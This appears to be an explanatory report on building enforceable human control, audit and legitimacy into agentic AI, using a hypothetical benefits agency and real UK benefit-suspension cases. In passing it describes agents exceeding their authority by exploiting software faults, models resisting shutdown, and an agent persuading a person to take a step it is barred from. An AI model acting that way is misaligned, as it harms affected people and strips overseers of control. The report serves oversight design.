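# Control, audit and institutional legitimacy as design requirements for agentic AI systems

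## Agentic systems and what it means to require something of their design

An agentic AI system combines an AI model with tools, memory and permissions so that it can choose and carry out steps towards a goal someone has set. For example, it can read receipts, fill in an expense claim and submit it, whereas a chatbot can explain how to file one. Such systems often act faster than anyone can review them. One proposal in AI governance is therefore that named people should be able to stop them, outsiders should be able to check what they did, and an institution with a recognised right to do so should answer for them. A stronger version is that these properties must be built in from the start, because nobody can add them properly once a system is in use.

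An early statement, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023), offered seven practices, including human approval for high-stakes actions and a reliable way to interrupt an agent. It also called for at least one human entity, meaning a person or a legal body such as a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Later publications put more weight on timing. The World Economic Forum's *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents* (2026) lists logging, auditability and oversight as features to build in from the start. Sharma's opinion article *From systems of record to systems of trust* (April 2026) tells business leaders to stop assuming that "compliance can be layered on after deployment". Sharma argues from an imagined purchasing agent that bargains a critical supplier into collapse, and cites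 no actual case of a control that came too late.

### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agentic system only produces text. Ordinary software around it, known as the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

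The model outputs requests for actions, and the harness, the software around the model, carries them out, so software can refuse any request at that point. How much protection this gives depends on the tools. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but tools from other companies have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides any agent into four parts (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs) and treats each as a possible point of oversight. A well-trained model can still do damage through a tool with too many permissions.

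The user controls the goal. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this control goal autonomy and contrast it with solution autonomy, which the system receives. The system works out the means and changes them as new information comes in. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the range of possible means grows combinatorially with the number of steps, and that the breaches organisations worry about often lie in a sequence of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to open a medical file and to send an email, but commit a breach by doing one after the other. Because there are so many possible sequences, a designer cannot list every bad one in advance.

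### A benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agentic system to review claims already in payment. An official gives it the goal of finding people who no longer qualify and preventing overpayments. The system can read claim files, query tax and travel records, write to claimants, and suspend payments. In one file it finds a flight abroad in August and no flight back. It infers that the claimant has emigrated and suspends her payment, but she came home through an airport whose records the agency does not receive.

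The details resemble real events. An anti-fraud scheme at HMRC, the UK tax authority, wrongly cut child benefit for people in Northern Ireland who had gone on holiday through Dublin Airport, for which the Home Office has no data. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* adds that HMRC had failed to check addresses against its own payroll records.

Automatic suspension has a precedent too. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to suspend every Universal Credit payment that its machine-learning fraud detector flagged. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported that a senior official told MPs in January 2024 that the department no longer did so. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* described this as apparently the first public acknowledgement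 of the change. The department maintained that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. That may well be true, but claimants stopped receiving money before that decision was made. Stevens's *Risky business* describes suspensions that lasted months with little or no explanation, and an MP who had heard from 29 constituents in this position. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the detector was still in use in April 2026.

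None of these was an agentic system in the full sense. Vendors now offer designs that come closer. Microsoft (2026), for example, has published one for benefits agencies with separate agents for eligibility, benefit calculation, fraud scoring and notices. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that officials in the US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their AI tools for food benefits only assist caseworkers, who still decide. The imagined agency goes further than those states by letting the system suspend a payment itself.

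### Developer, deployer, user and affected person

Four parties are involved in that suspension. The developer is the AI company that trained the model. The deployer is the contractor that adapted the model to benefits work and connected it to the payment system. The agency is the user, since its official sets the goal. The claimant is the affected person, who is subject to the system's actions but did not choose it. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the terms for them vary between texts. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for what is here the user, so under the Act the agency would be the deployer.

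Reed and colleagues explain why none of the four has a complete picture. The developer knows the model's limitations and common failures but not what people will use it for. The deployer adapts the system to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user understands the task best but may never hear of faults that others found further up the supply chain. Sometimes companies withhold this information as commercially confidential, and sometimes the company that created a risk has not noticed it. There are also risks that no single company created. In the benefits case, one database lacks an airport and one model treats a missing return flight as emigration. Each fault might be harmless alone, and they combine only when the system is running. The claimant knows nothing about the system, but she is best placed to spot the mistake because she knows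 where she lives.

Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for things it could neither know nor control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and have regulation recognise the other parties' contributions. Shavit and colleagues had worried about the opposite result, in which every party can blame another and none is held liable. They demand that at least one entity be accountable however responsibility is divided, which is compatible with Reed and colleagues' proposal.

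### What counts as a design requirement

A design requirement is a property that makers must build into a system and that someone can test before release. For the benefits agency, one requirement might be that the system cannot suspend a payment until a named caseworker has approved it. This is straightforward to test in principle. Engineers have the model request suspensions with no approval on file, in as many ways as they can devise, and check whether the payment software blocks every request.

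A written policy with the same content would instruct staff but leave the software unchanged. Governance frameworks mostly work at this level. As *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) observes, they set objectives and processes for organisations but do not specify an implementation. The DWP had a policy of this kind in its guidance dated April 2023, which appeared to provide for "vulnerability checks" on flagged claims before any suspension. A legal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, published by the Public Law Project (2024), objected that it was unclear how the guidance operated in practice and that it might not be protecting vulnerable claimants. That is one side's case in a dispute, and nobody can settle the point by reading the guidance. A test could show whether the software would allow a suspension without a check.

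Developers can also train a model to be careful. Anthropic rewards its model, Claude, for pausing in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This training produces a tendency that holds on average. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that a developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies and users downstream, and the difficulty remains. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), company co-founder Chris Olah describes such models as grown more than built, since researchers set the conditions and cannot always predict what emerges. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) describe what they call tool fencing, a limit that does not depend on the model. The tool checks each request and rejects any outside its bounds, even if the model repeats it.

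Limits on an agent's actions leave gaps that a well-behaved model can help to cover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists among its limitations that it governs action and not model behaviour. An agent that cannot suspend a payment can still send a caseworker a confident, mistaken recommendation, and the caseworker may approve it. Shavit and colleagues foresaw a similar problem, in which an agent emails a person and persuades them to take a step the agent is barred from taking. The benefits agency would want a careful model as well as limits on its actions, but it can promise only the limits.

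A legal duty is a different kind of requirement because it binds people and organisations, so someone must translate it into software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists benefits among the areas where agentic systems may fall into high-risk categories. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that providers have design obligations because oversight must be effective. This argument assumes that overseers who only react to events will not be effective enough.

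*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a format for doing this. Each constraint specifies its legal source, the condition that must hold, the point in the agent loop at which the software checks it, and the response if it fails. For the benefits agency, the source would be Article 14 and the condition would be approval from a named caseworker. The software would check for that approval just before the payment system changes a status and, if it were missing, would hold the case and alert the caseworker. Besanson tested the approach over 50 randomised runs of a simulated purchasing task. With exact conditions, the system never broke a hard constraint. When Besanson introduced errors into the conditions or the enforcement, the remaining violations tracked those errors. This result follows almost directly from the design, and it shows how much depends on somebody writing the right condition. The architecture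 does not resolve whether a condition captures what a regulator means by an obligation, which Besanson treats as an institutional question.

### Four moments that could be "the start"

If a property must be present from the start, "the start" could mean when the developer trains the model, when the deployer builds the system around it, when someone configures that system for a use, or when a legislature founds the institution that will be accountable for the system. What can still be changed afterwards depends greatly on which of these is meant.

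After training, the developer can train the model further or replace it, and a deployer may be able to adjust it with its own data. The benefits agency can usually do none of these, though it can ask for a different model. It would then have to test the whole system again, because the harness contains assumptions about what the old model could not do.

Architecture is harder to revise than it looks because systems depend on older ones. For example, an agent could write a draft suspension that takes effect only when a person confirms it. Safin and Balta note that this works easily if the official database supports provisional records. If it does not, engineers can put a separate holding layer in front of it, which slows the process. The Five-Plane architecture also depends on the software beneath it. It loses most of its defensive value if that software exposes only one of the points where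 the architecture needs to intervene, and it cannot make the software expose the others. If the deployer starts logging the agent's reasons only after the system is in use, it cannot recover the reasons for earlier decisions that nobody logged.

Configuration is the easiest to change, so controls at this level are also the easiest to remove. The same model can have read-only access to a database in one office and write access in another. In Codex, a user can change the approval settings mid-conversation, and the harness adds a message to inform the model. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The design had an expert approve each dispatch, but as the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped that step from the working version and sent only low-confidence items to a person. This was probably sensible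 when an error meant only misdirected post, but a benefits agency could just as quickly make the same change to how it approves suspensions.

The software usually enters a much older institution, whose founding law determines who may stop a payment and who may appeal, and engineers cannot change those rules. Jamie Thunder of Z2K, an anti-poverty charity, told Big Issue that claimants could not formally challenge a Universal Credit suspension because it was not a decision to close the claim. The DWP was able to end automatic suspension as a matter of policy, but changing the fraud detector could not have created a right of appeal against suspensions. Lawmakers would have to create that right.

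### How the three requirements depend on one another

Enforceable control means that a named person or body can limit, halt or reverse the system's actions without the model's cooperation. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, and on whose authority, from a record made at the time. Institutional legitimacy means that the body accountable for the system has a recognised right to exercise the power in question over the people affected.

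Suppose the benefits agency has only a switch that halts all suspensions at once. The official who controls it sees overpayments falling and has no reason to use it, while the claimant's letters go to a different office. If the agency also keeps a complete record, an auditor can discover that the system treats every missing return flight as emigration. But if the auditor may only write to the agency, and nobody there has a duty to reply, the payments stay suspended. An agency that accepts responsibility but has neither the switch nor the record is no better off, since it can apologise to the claimant but cannot tell how many others are affected.

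Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that oversight cannot by itself make delegation legitimate if users were unable to authorise the delegation, set its scope or contest its results. Mateescu is writing about people who hand their own affairs to an agent, such as a user who lets software book travel, whereas the benefits claimant did not delegate anything. Any right the agency has to let a machine stop her income must therefore come from something other than her consent to the software.

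## Enforceable human control and how it is built

Enforceable control, as defined above, consists of the powers to limit, halt and reverse a system's actions. Limits are set before the system acts and restrict what it can do, to whom and how often. A halt stops the system while it is running. A reversal restores what an action changed. At the benefits agency, a manager might cap payment suspensions at 50 a day, stop the system when complaints come in, and then reinstate the payments with arrears.

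The definition requires a named person because nobody has control if everyone expects someone else to use the switch. The Trust Graph's *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control*, an essay on agent governance, similarly requires that a specific organisation bear responsibility for each deployed agent and have the operational authority to revoke its permissions. The words "without the model's cooperation" exclude any control that works by instructing the model. If the manager types "stop suspending payments" and the model complies, she has still relied on its cooperation.

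### Related concepts

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part somewhere in a process, but it doesn't specify what that person can do. In the DWP's fraud checks, the person decided only after the payments had stopped. A system can also have firm limits without a human in the loop. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Nobody approves its individual steps, but it has only read access to outside sources, so it cannot alter an official record.

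Meaningful human control is a broader idea that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a philosophical definition with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

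The benefits agency could have an excellent off switch and still fail both conditions. The agency checks travel records to stop paying people who have moved abroad, and a system that treats every missing return flight as emigration does not track that reason. If nobody at the agency or the contractor could understand how the system used those records, the tracing condition fails too. Conversely, a system might track its designers' reasons very well even though nobody could stop it. Enforceable control is the narrower property, and a person who has it can use it badly, but engineers can test for it before release. It is much harder to test whether a system responds to moral reasons.

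Corrigibility is a model's trained willingness to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. Its absence worries AI safety researchers because a system that pursues a goal cannot reach it once shut down, and so has a reason to resist. Enforceable control has to work even on a model that lacks corrigibility and does not stop when told to.

A corrigible model and external controls are still useful together. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, mentions documented cases of agents that exceeded their authority by finding and exploiting software faults. The controls around a model are also software, and some of them will have faults, but a corrigible model is less likely to look for those faults.

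### One action, from request to revocation

The enforcement layer is software that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each action the model requests. Published designs differ in detail, but most would handle the suspension of the claimant's payment in roughly the same steps.

The model first outputs a request to suspend one payment, with its reason and a pointer to the travel record. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes restricting the model to a fixed set of high-level requests like this one. The model could request a suspension but could not write to the database, because only the enforcement layer would turn approved requests into changes. The restriction is meant to stop a model from combining small permitted actions into a forbidden one.

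The enforcement layer then checks the request against a mandate that a responsible person wrote in advance and that the model cannot create, modify or revoke. Haryanto's mandates contain a goal in plain language, rules that a computer can check exactly, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date, and the name of the person who decides anything out of scope. For example, a finance agent may recommend spending if the company would still have at least six months of cash, and must otherwise refer the matter to the chief financial officer. After the check, the layer allows, denies or escalates the request.

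If the exact rules allow a request, a second language model checks it against the guidance for actions that obey the letter of the mandate but defeat its purpose. This second model can change an approval to a refusal or a referral, but it cannot overturn a refusal. The ordering is sensible because language models make mistakes, and a mistake by the second model might block a proper suspension but could not allow one that the exact rules had refused. Haryanto presents the design as a concept and leaves building and testing it to future work, so the case for it rests on such reasoning rather than on trials.

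*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) also expresses the rules as code, and links each rule to a register of each tool's risks. In its hospital example, a diagnostic agent can read but not change health records, and only those of patients assigned to the clinician making the request. Bucci and colleagues add that one component should decide whether an action is permitted and another should carry out the decision. If a single component does both, an investigator cannot later tell an authorised action from one that bypassed the decision.

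Sometimes the enforcement layer cannot complete a check, perhaps because a database is offline. According to Bucci and colleagues, most systems then proceed without the check. They recommend refusing by default, with explicit exceptions for cases such as emergency access, where refusal could do more harm than a mistake. The benefits agency would need to consider each action separately, because refusing a payment would leave the claimant without her money, while refusing a suspension would not.

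If the request passes, the enforcement layer issues a credential, a digital key that the payment system will accept. A narrow credential works for one operation on one case, and a short-lived one expires within minutes. One mistake by an agent with a permanent key to the whole database could affect every claimant. Bucci and colleagues treat expiry as a practical safeguard for the more basic principle that authority should end when the reason for it ends. If the claimant produces a boarding pass and the caseworker closes the query, permission to suspend her payment should end immediately, even if the credential has a few minutes left.

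Because a suspension cuts off someone's income, this request must also wait at an approval gate for a caseworker. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a set step, from an escalation, in which the agent pauses when it judges that it should not continue alone. Only the checkpoint counts as enforceable control, since this escalation happens only if the agent notices a problem. Khan and colleagues use "escalation" for a different mechanism, in which software sends an action to a person whenever it belongs to a class the designers marked in advance. That mechanism also counts as enforceable control. The reviewer sees the action, its rationale and its projected effects, and can approve, modify or deny the action. How well people review actions is a separate problem, and asking them to review every trivial one makes it worse.

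An approval has to apply to one exact request. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents, so a valid permission could be paired with the wrong request. A single signature covering both fixed the problem.

A caseworker may take hours to respond, and the facts can change in the meantime. Bucci and colleagues therefore want the enforcement layer to check authority at the moment of execution, regardless of any earlier check. Haryanto also wants it to mark a request as stale when any of the evidence behind it changes, and to block the request until the model has recomputed it. If at noon the agency found a record of the claimant's return, the suspension the model requested at nine would lapse, even if a caseworker had approved it at eleven.

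Finally, an official may revoke the permission. Bucci and colleagues point out that this creates an unavoidable race, because an action may reach the payment system just before the revocation does. Designers can decide how long the race lasts. If the payment system looks up the current permissions before every action, a revocation takes effect at the next lookup. If it accepts any key that has not expired, a five-minute key can keep working for up to five minutes after the official revokes it.

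### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent with a large task often starts other agents to do parts of it. The benefits system might start one sub-agent to query travel records and another to draft letters, and each needs some authority. Bucci and colleagues hold that a delegate may pass on all the authority it has, but never more. Otherwise, a parent agent could get around any limit by starting a sub-agent to do what the parent was not allowed to do.

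If every agent's authority is a subset of its parent's, no agent has more authority than the official who started the task, however long the chain is. This only works if software enforces the rule at every link, because one link that adds authority breaks the guarantee for every agent below it. The rule also applies to the first agent in the chain, so if a trainee has no power to suspend payments, an agent the trainee starts should not have it either.

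Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding delegation altogether backfires, because agents that cannot pass on a small part of their authority end up sharing all of it. For example, a parent agent that could not create a key for travel records alone would have to lend the sub-agent its own key, which also gives access to the payment system.

The subset rule leaves one gap. Bucci and colleagues accept that a sub-agent can combine permissions it holds from elsewhere with those its parent passed down. Permissions that are harmless separately, such as those to open a medical file and to send an email, may be harmful together. Bucci and colleagues conclude that something has to evaluate all of an agent's active permissions together when the agent acts. This is considerably harder than comparing a sub-agent's permissions with its parent's, because the permissions may come from organisations that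 do not know about one another.

### How many actions get through

A halt only prevents actions that have not happened yet. A simple formula gives the number that happen first:

actions let through = action rate × (detection time + decision time + halt time)

Detection time runs from the first faulty action until someone receives an alert. Decision time runs from the alert until an authorised person orders a halt, and halt time runs from that order until the system stops.

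Suppose an agent acts once every five seconds, an alert takes 30 minutes to reach someone, that person takes 30 minutes to decide, and the system takes 35 seconds to halt. (The values are illustrative, although the 30-minute and 35-second figures come from real systems.) In those 3,635 seconds the agent takes 727 actions, of which 360 come before the alert arrives, 360 while the person is deciding, and only seven after the halt order.

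Making the off switch faster therefore achieves very little in this example. An instantaneous halt would still let 720 actions through, whereas halving the detection time would prevent 180. Software that halted the agent as soon as the alert went out would remove the decision time and cut the total to 367. However, each false alarm would then stop legitimate work until someone restarted it.

The benefits agency could take far longer to detect a problem. Suppose the system suspends one payment every five minutes, day and night, and two weeks pass before the claimants' letters reach someone who sees the pattern. By then it has suspended 4,032 payments. Many of the suspensions may be correct, but the agency will have to review them all to find out which. A halt that takes 35 seconds would add about a tenth of a suspension to the total.

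Limits help because they reduce the action rate. With a cap of 50 suspensions a day, there would be at most 700 in the two weeks. An approval gate goes further because a caseworker reviews each suspension before it happens and can block it if they spot the error. However, every correct suspension has to wait for approval too. Adding agents increases the action rate. A hundred copies of the five-second agent with the same fault would take 72,700 actions before they stopped.

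Some designs try to speed up detection with software that monitors for drift, a gradual departure from the declared task. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a hospital agent that should be summarising one patient's record begins to query the entire database, and the monitor halts it and flags it for review. Such a monitor would probably not have helped the claimant, because her suspension was the kind of action the official had set the system to take. The mistake was the inference from a missing flight, and the agency would have had to learn of it from her or from an independent check of a sample of cases.

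The formula counts actions without weighing the harm each one does, and one wrongful suspension may matter more than 700 misfiled notes. It also assumes a steady rate, while real agents often work in bursts. It is still useful because it turns "someone can stop the system" into a number. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but The Trust Graph criticises it for specifying no tolerance or test, which lets an operator comply with any kill switch. The essay prefers the approach of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which requires financial firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and test themselves against it. The benefits agency could do the same by deciding how many wrongful suspensions it could tolerate, planting a known fault in a rehearsal, and measuring the time from the first bad action to the last.

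The Trust Graph's own test for agents is narrower than this because it starts timing at the harm signal, not at the first bad action. A revocation signal must then reach the agent's reasoning within one inference cycle, roughly one run of the model. No person could decide that quickly, so software would have to order the halt. If the alert is the harm signal, a system that passed the test would avoid up to 367 of the 727 actions in the example above but would still take the 360 that come before the alert. The test also relies on the model to act on the signal, so passing it would not amount to enforceable control unless the enforcement layer blocked further actions at the same time.

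### Hard cases

#### Halting halfway through a transfer

To move a claimant's payments to a new bank account, the system might delete the old account details and then enter the new ones. If someone halts it between those two steps, the agency has no account on file and the claimant's next payment fails. Within one database, engineers can avoid this by grouping the steps into a transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was. If the steps involve separate organisations, such as the agency and a bank, engineers usually have to write an action that undoes the first step. After a halt order, the system should therefore start nothing new and bring unfinished work to a safe state, and the time this takes is part of the halt time.

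The Trust Graph gives a hypothetical example in which no safe state is available. A client tells an investment firm to move from an aggressive to a conservative strategy, and an agent begins a two-day rebalancing of the portfolio. The agent obeys a hold instruction on the second day, but three trades have already settled. The client may now have a portfolio that suits neither strategy.

The scope of a halt matters too. If the benefits system also releases payments, a switch that stops everything would stop payments to the people it was meant to protect. The agency would need a separate switch that stops only suspensions.

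#### Irreversible actions

In another of the essay's examples, a sales agent emails a potential customer who is in a legal dispute with the company. Someone revokes the agent's permission after it has sent the email but before it schedules a follow-up meeting. The revocation prevents the meeting, but nobody can unsend the email.

Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A director's approval does not make an email easier to recall. They separate drafts and pending records, which are easy to undo, from final submissions and payments, which may require a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. The Trust Graph would require the deployer to arrange compensation for an irreversible action before the agent may take it. Because such actions cannot be undone, control over them has to come from limits and approval beforehand.

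The agency should classify actions by what they do to claimants. It can reinstate a suspended payment and pay the arrears, but that does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A designer who looks only at the database would therefore wrongly classify suspensions as reversible.

#### Two authorised people who disagree

The definition requires a named person with the power to halt the system, but the head of fraud may order it to continue while the head of claimant services orders it to stop. Haryanto would require every system to have a policy for such conflicts, with rules about whose mandate takes precedence, a way to apply several sets of limits at once, and referral to a person when the mandates cannot be reconciled. Haryanto leaves open the exact logic for resolving these conflicts.

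The obvious way to resolve conflicting limits is to apply the stricter one. If one manager allows 50 suspensions a day and another allows 30, the system stops at 30. The agency could also let either manager halt the system and require both to restart it. That seems right for suspensions, because halting them leaves people with their income, but in a system that pays people it would let either manager block payments. The agency has to decide which manager should prevail, since software can only apply the rule the agency chooses.

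#### Open-weight models

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers and software can run a copy, adapt it and connect it to tools. The developer cannot halt those copies or limit what they do, and often will not know that they exist. Whoever runs a copy can also train it further, which can weaken or remove any corrigibility from the original training.

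An open-weight model can still be suitable for the benefits agency. If the agency runs one on its own servers behind its own enforcement layer, its officials can limit and halt the system as well as they could with any other model. They may have more control, because no supplier can change or withdraw the model without their agreement. Enforceable control is a property of the whole system, so two systems with the same weights can differ completely in how well officials can control them.

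People who run a model and do not want an enforcement layer can ignore the requirement to build one, and then nobody else may be able to halt the system. A bank or payment system can still check every request it receives and refuse those without valid authority, whichever model produced them. This protects that service, but the agent keeps running and can try others. For open-weight models, the requirement to build agentic systems so that named people can stop them therefore needs support from laws that bind operators, or from defences in the services that agents use.

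### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control as companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways humans can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model would therefore have to fail a task if it could finish only by working around the rules. If the benefits system needed a caseworker's approval to suspend a payment and every caseworker was away, it would have to report that it could not suspend the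 payment.

*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code sets out principles that Microsoft planned to use in training its models but was not yet using. The company intended to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027. In this report's terms, the code is about corrigibility, and it provides enforceable control only where someone builds a matching mechanism outside the model.

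Shutdown is the easiest provision to enforce technically, because whoever runs the computers can cut off the model's access to its tools whether or not it has learned to accept this. The ban on evading human oversight, which Woollacott also reports, can be only partly enforced. Software can prevent a model from editing its own permissions or deleting records of its actions, but it cannot make the model candid with the person reviewing its work. The requirement to communicate understandably is also only partly enforceable, because an enforcement layer can reject a request that arrives without a stated reason but cannot reliably check whether a stated reason is the real one.

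The rule about failing a task depends partly on the enforcement layer and partly on training. If the model requests a suspension without approval, the enforcement layer blocks the request and the task fails, however the model was trained. But the enforcement layer can only block workarounds that match a written rule. The agency would have to rely on training to prevent harmful sequences of permitted actions that nobody anticipated. A provision like Microsoft's could help most here, if the training works.

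The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A benefits agency that rented another company's model through Microsoft could not rely on the code, but its own approval gate would work equally well with either kind of model.

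## How well people oversee systems that act faster than they do

An approval gate lets a caseworker block a wrongful suspension, but it protects the claimant only if the caseworker notices the mistake. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed more errors than they caught. Most of this research concerns programming, where people already use agents heavily and researchers can check objectively whether the work is right. The error rates may not carry over to benefits claims, but caseworkers, like programmers, would be supervising a fast system that is usually right and gives little sign when it is wrong.

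### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises earlier research that separates errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. A caseworker would make an error of commission by approving the suspension when the claimant's file contains a recent letter from her home address.

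Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made an automatic check fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

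A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment also had no comparison group that reviewed human-written code. Some of the defects were hard to find, and participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

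A clearer display may not make people much more accurate at overseeing an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In these studies, people reading the agent's list of steps missed small but important errors. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The benefits agency could show its caseworkers the assumption that a missing return flight means emigration, but it would have to test whether they then questioned it.

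### Loss of skill

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for and weigh evidence, and newcomers may never learn to do the task.

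The evidence that people's supervisory skills decline is less direct than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues draw on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that people who supervise agents for a year get worse at it.

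There is better evidence that skill matters to oversight. In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that the six beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. How often participants used agents made no difference. These results cannot show that anyone's skill declined, but they suggest that practice in supervising agents is a poor substitute for being able to do the work. The benefits agency may start with caseworkers who have assessed claims by hand for years, and later replace them with people who have only approved an agent's assessments.

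### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they looked at those more critically. In a quarter of interactive sessions, people avoid the requests altogether by starting with permission checks switched off.

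Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few requests.

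The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also published the results to support a product that replaces most human approvals. Caseworkers who know that a claimant depends on them might do much better than 13.6%. They would still have to avoid the decline over a long session, because the benefits agent could send them hundreds of requests a day.

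### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials be free to override it, and others call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies assume. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

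Giving officials more freedom to disagree with an algorithm doesn't necessarily help. Green cites evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In these cases the judges added errors and bias of their own.

The second part of the argument is that officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected if they believe a person will catch its mistakes. Green's example is the Austrian Public Employment Service, which promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, and answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can also blame the reviewer for problems that its leaders or suppliers created. The DWP similarly offered reassurance that staff always made the final decision on fraud.

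Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and predictions, and some of it suggests that oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, but adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system with an unjust purpose. At the benefits agency, careful caseworkers might correct every wrong inference from a travel record but would have no say in whether the agency should be searching claimants' travel records.

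### What Article 14 demands

Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

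Engineers can build and test the means to override and stop a system. Detecting anomalies is harder to ensure because it depends on the overseer. The programming experiment suggests that people cope when software makes a failure visible but often miss errors that look plausible. On present evidence, an agency cannot assume that its overseers will meet this part of Article 14 just because it has appointed and trained them.

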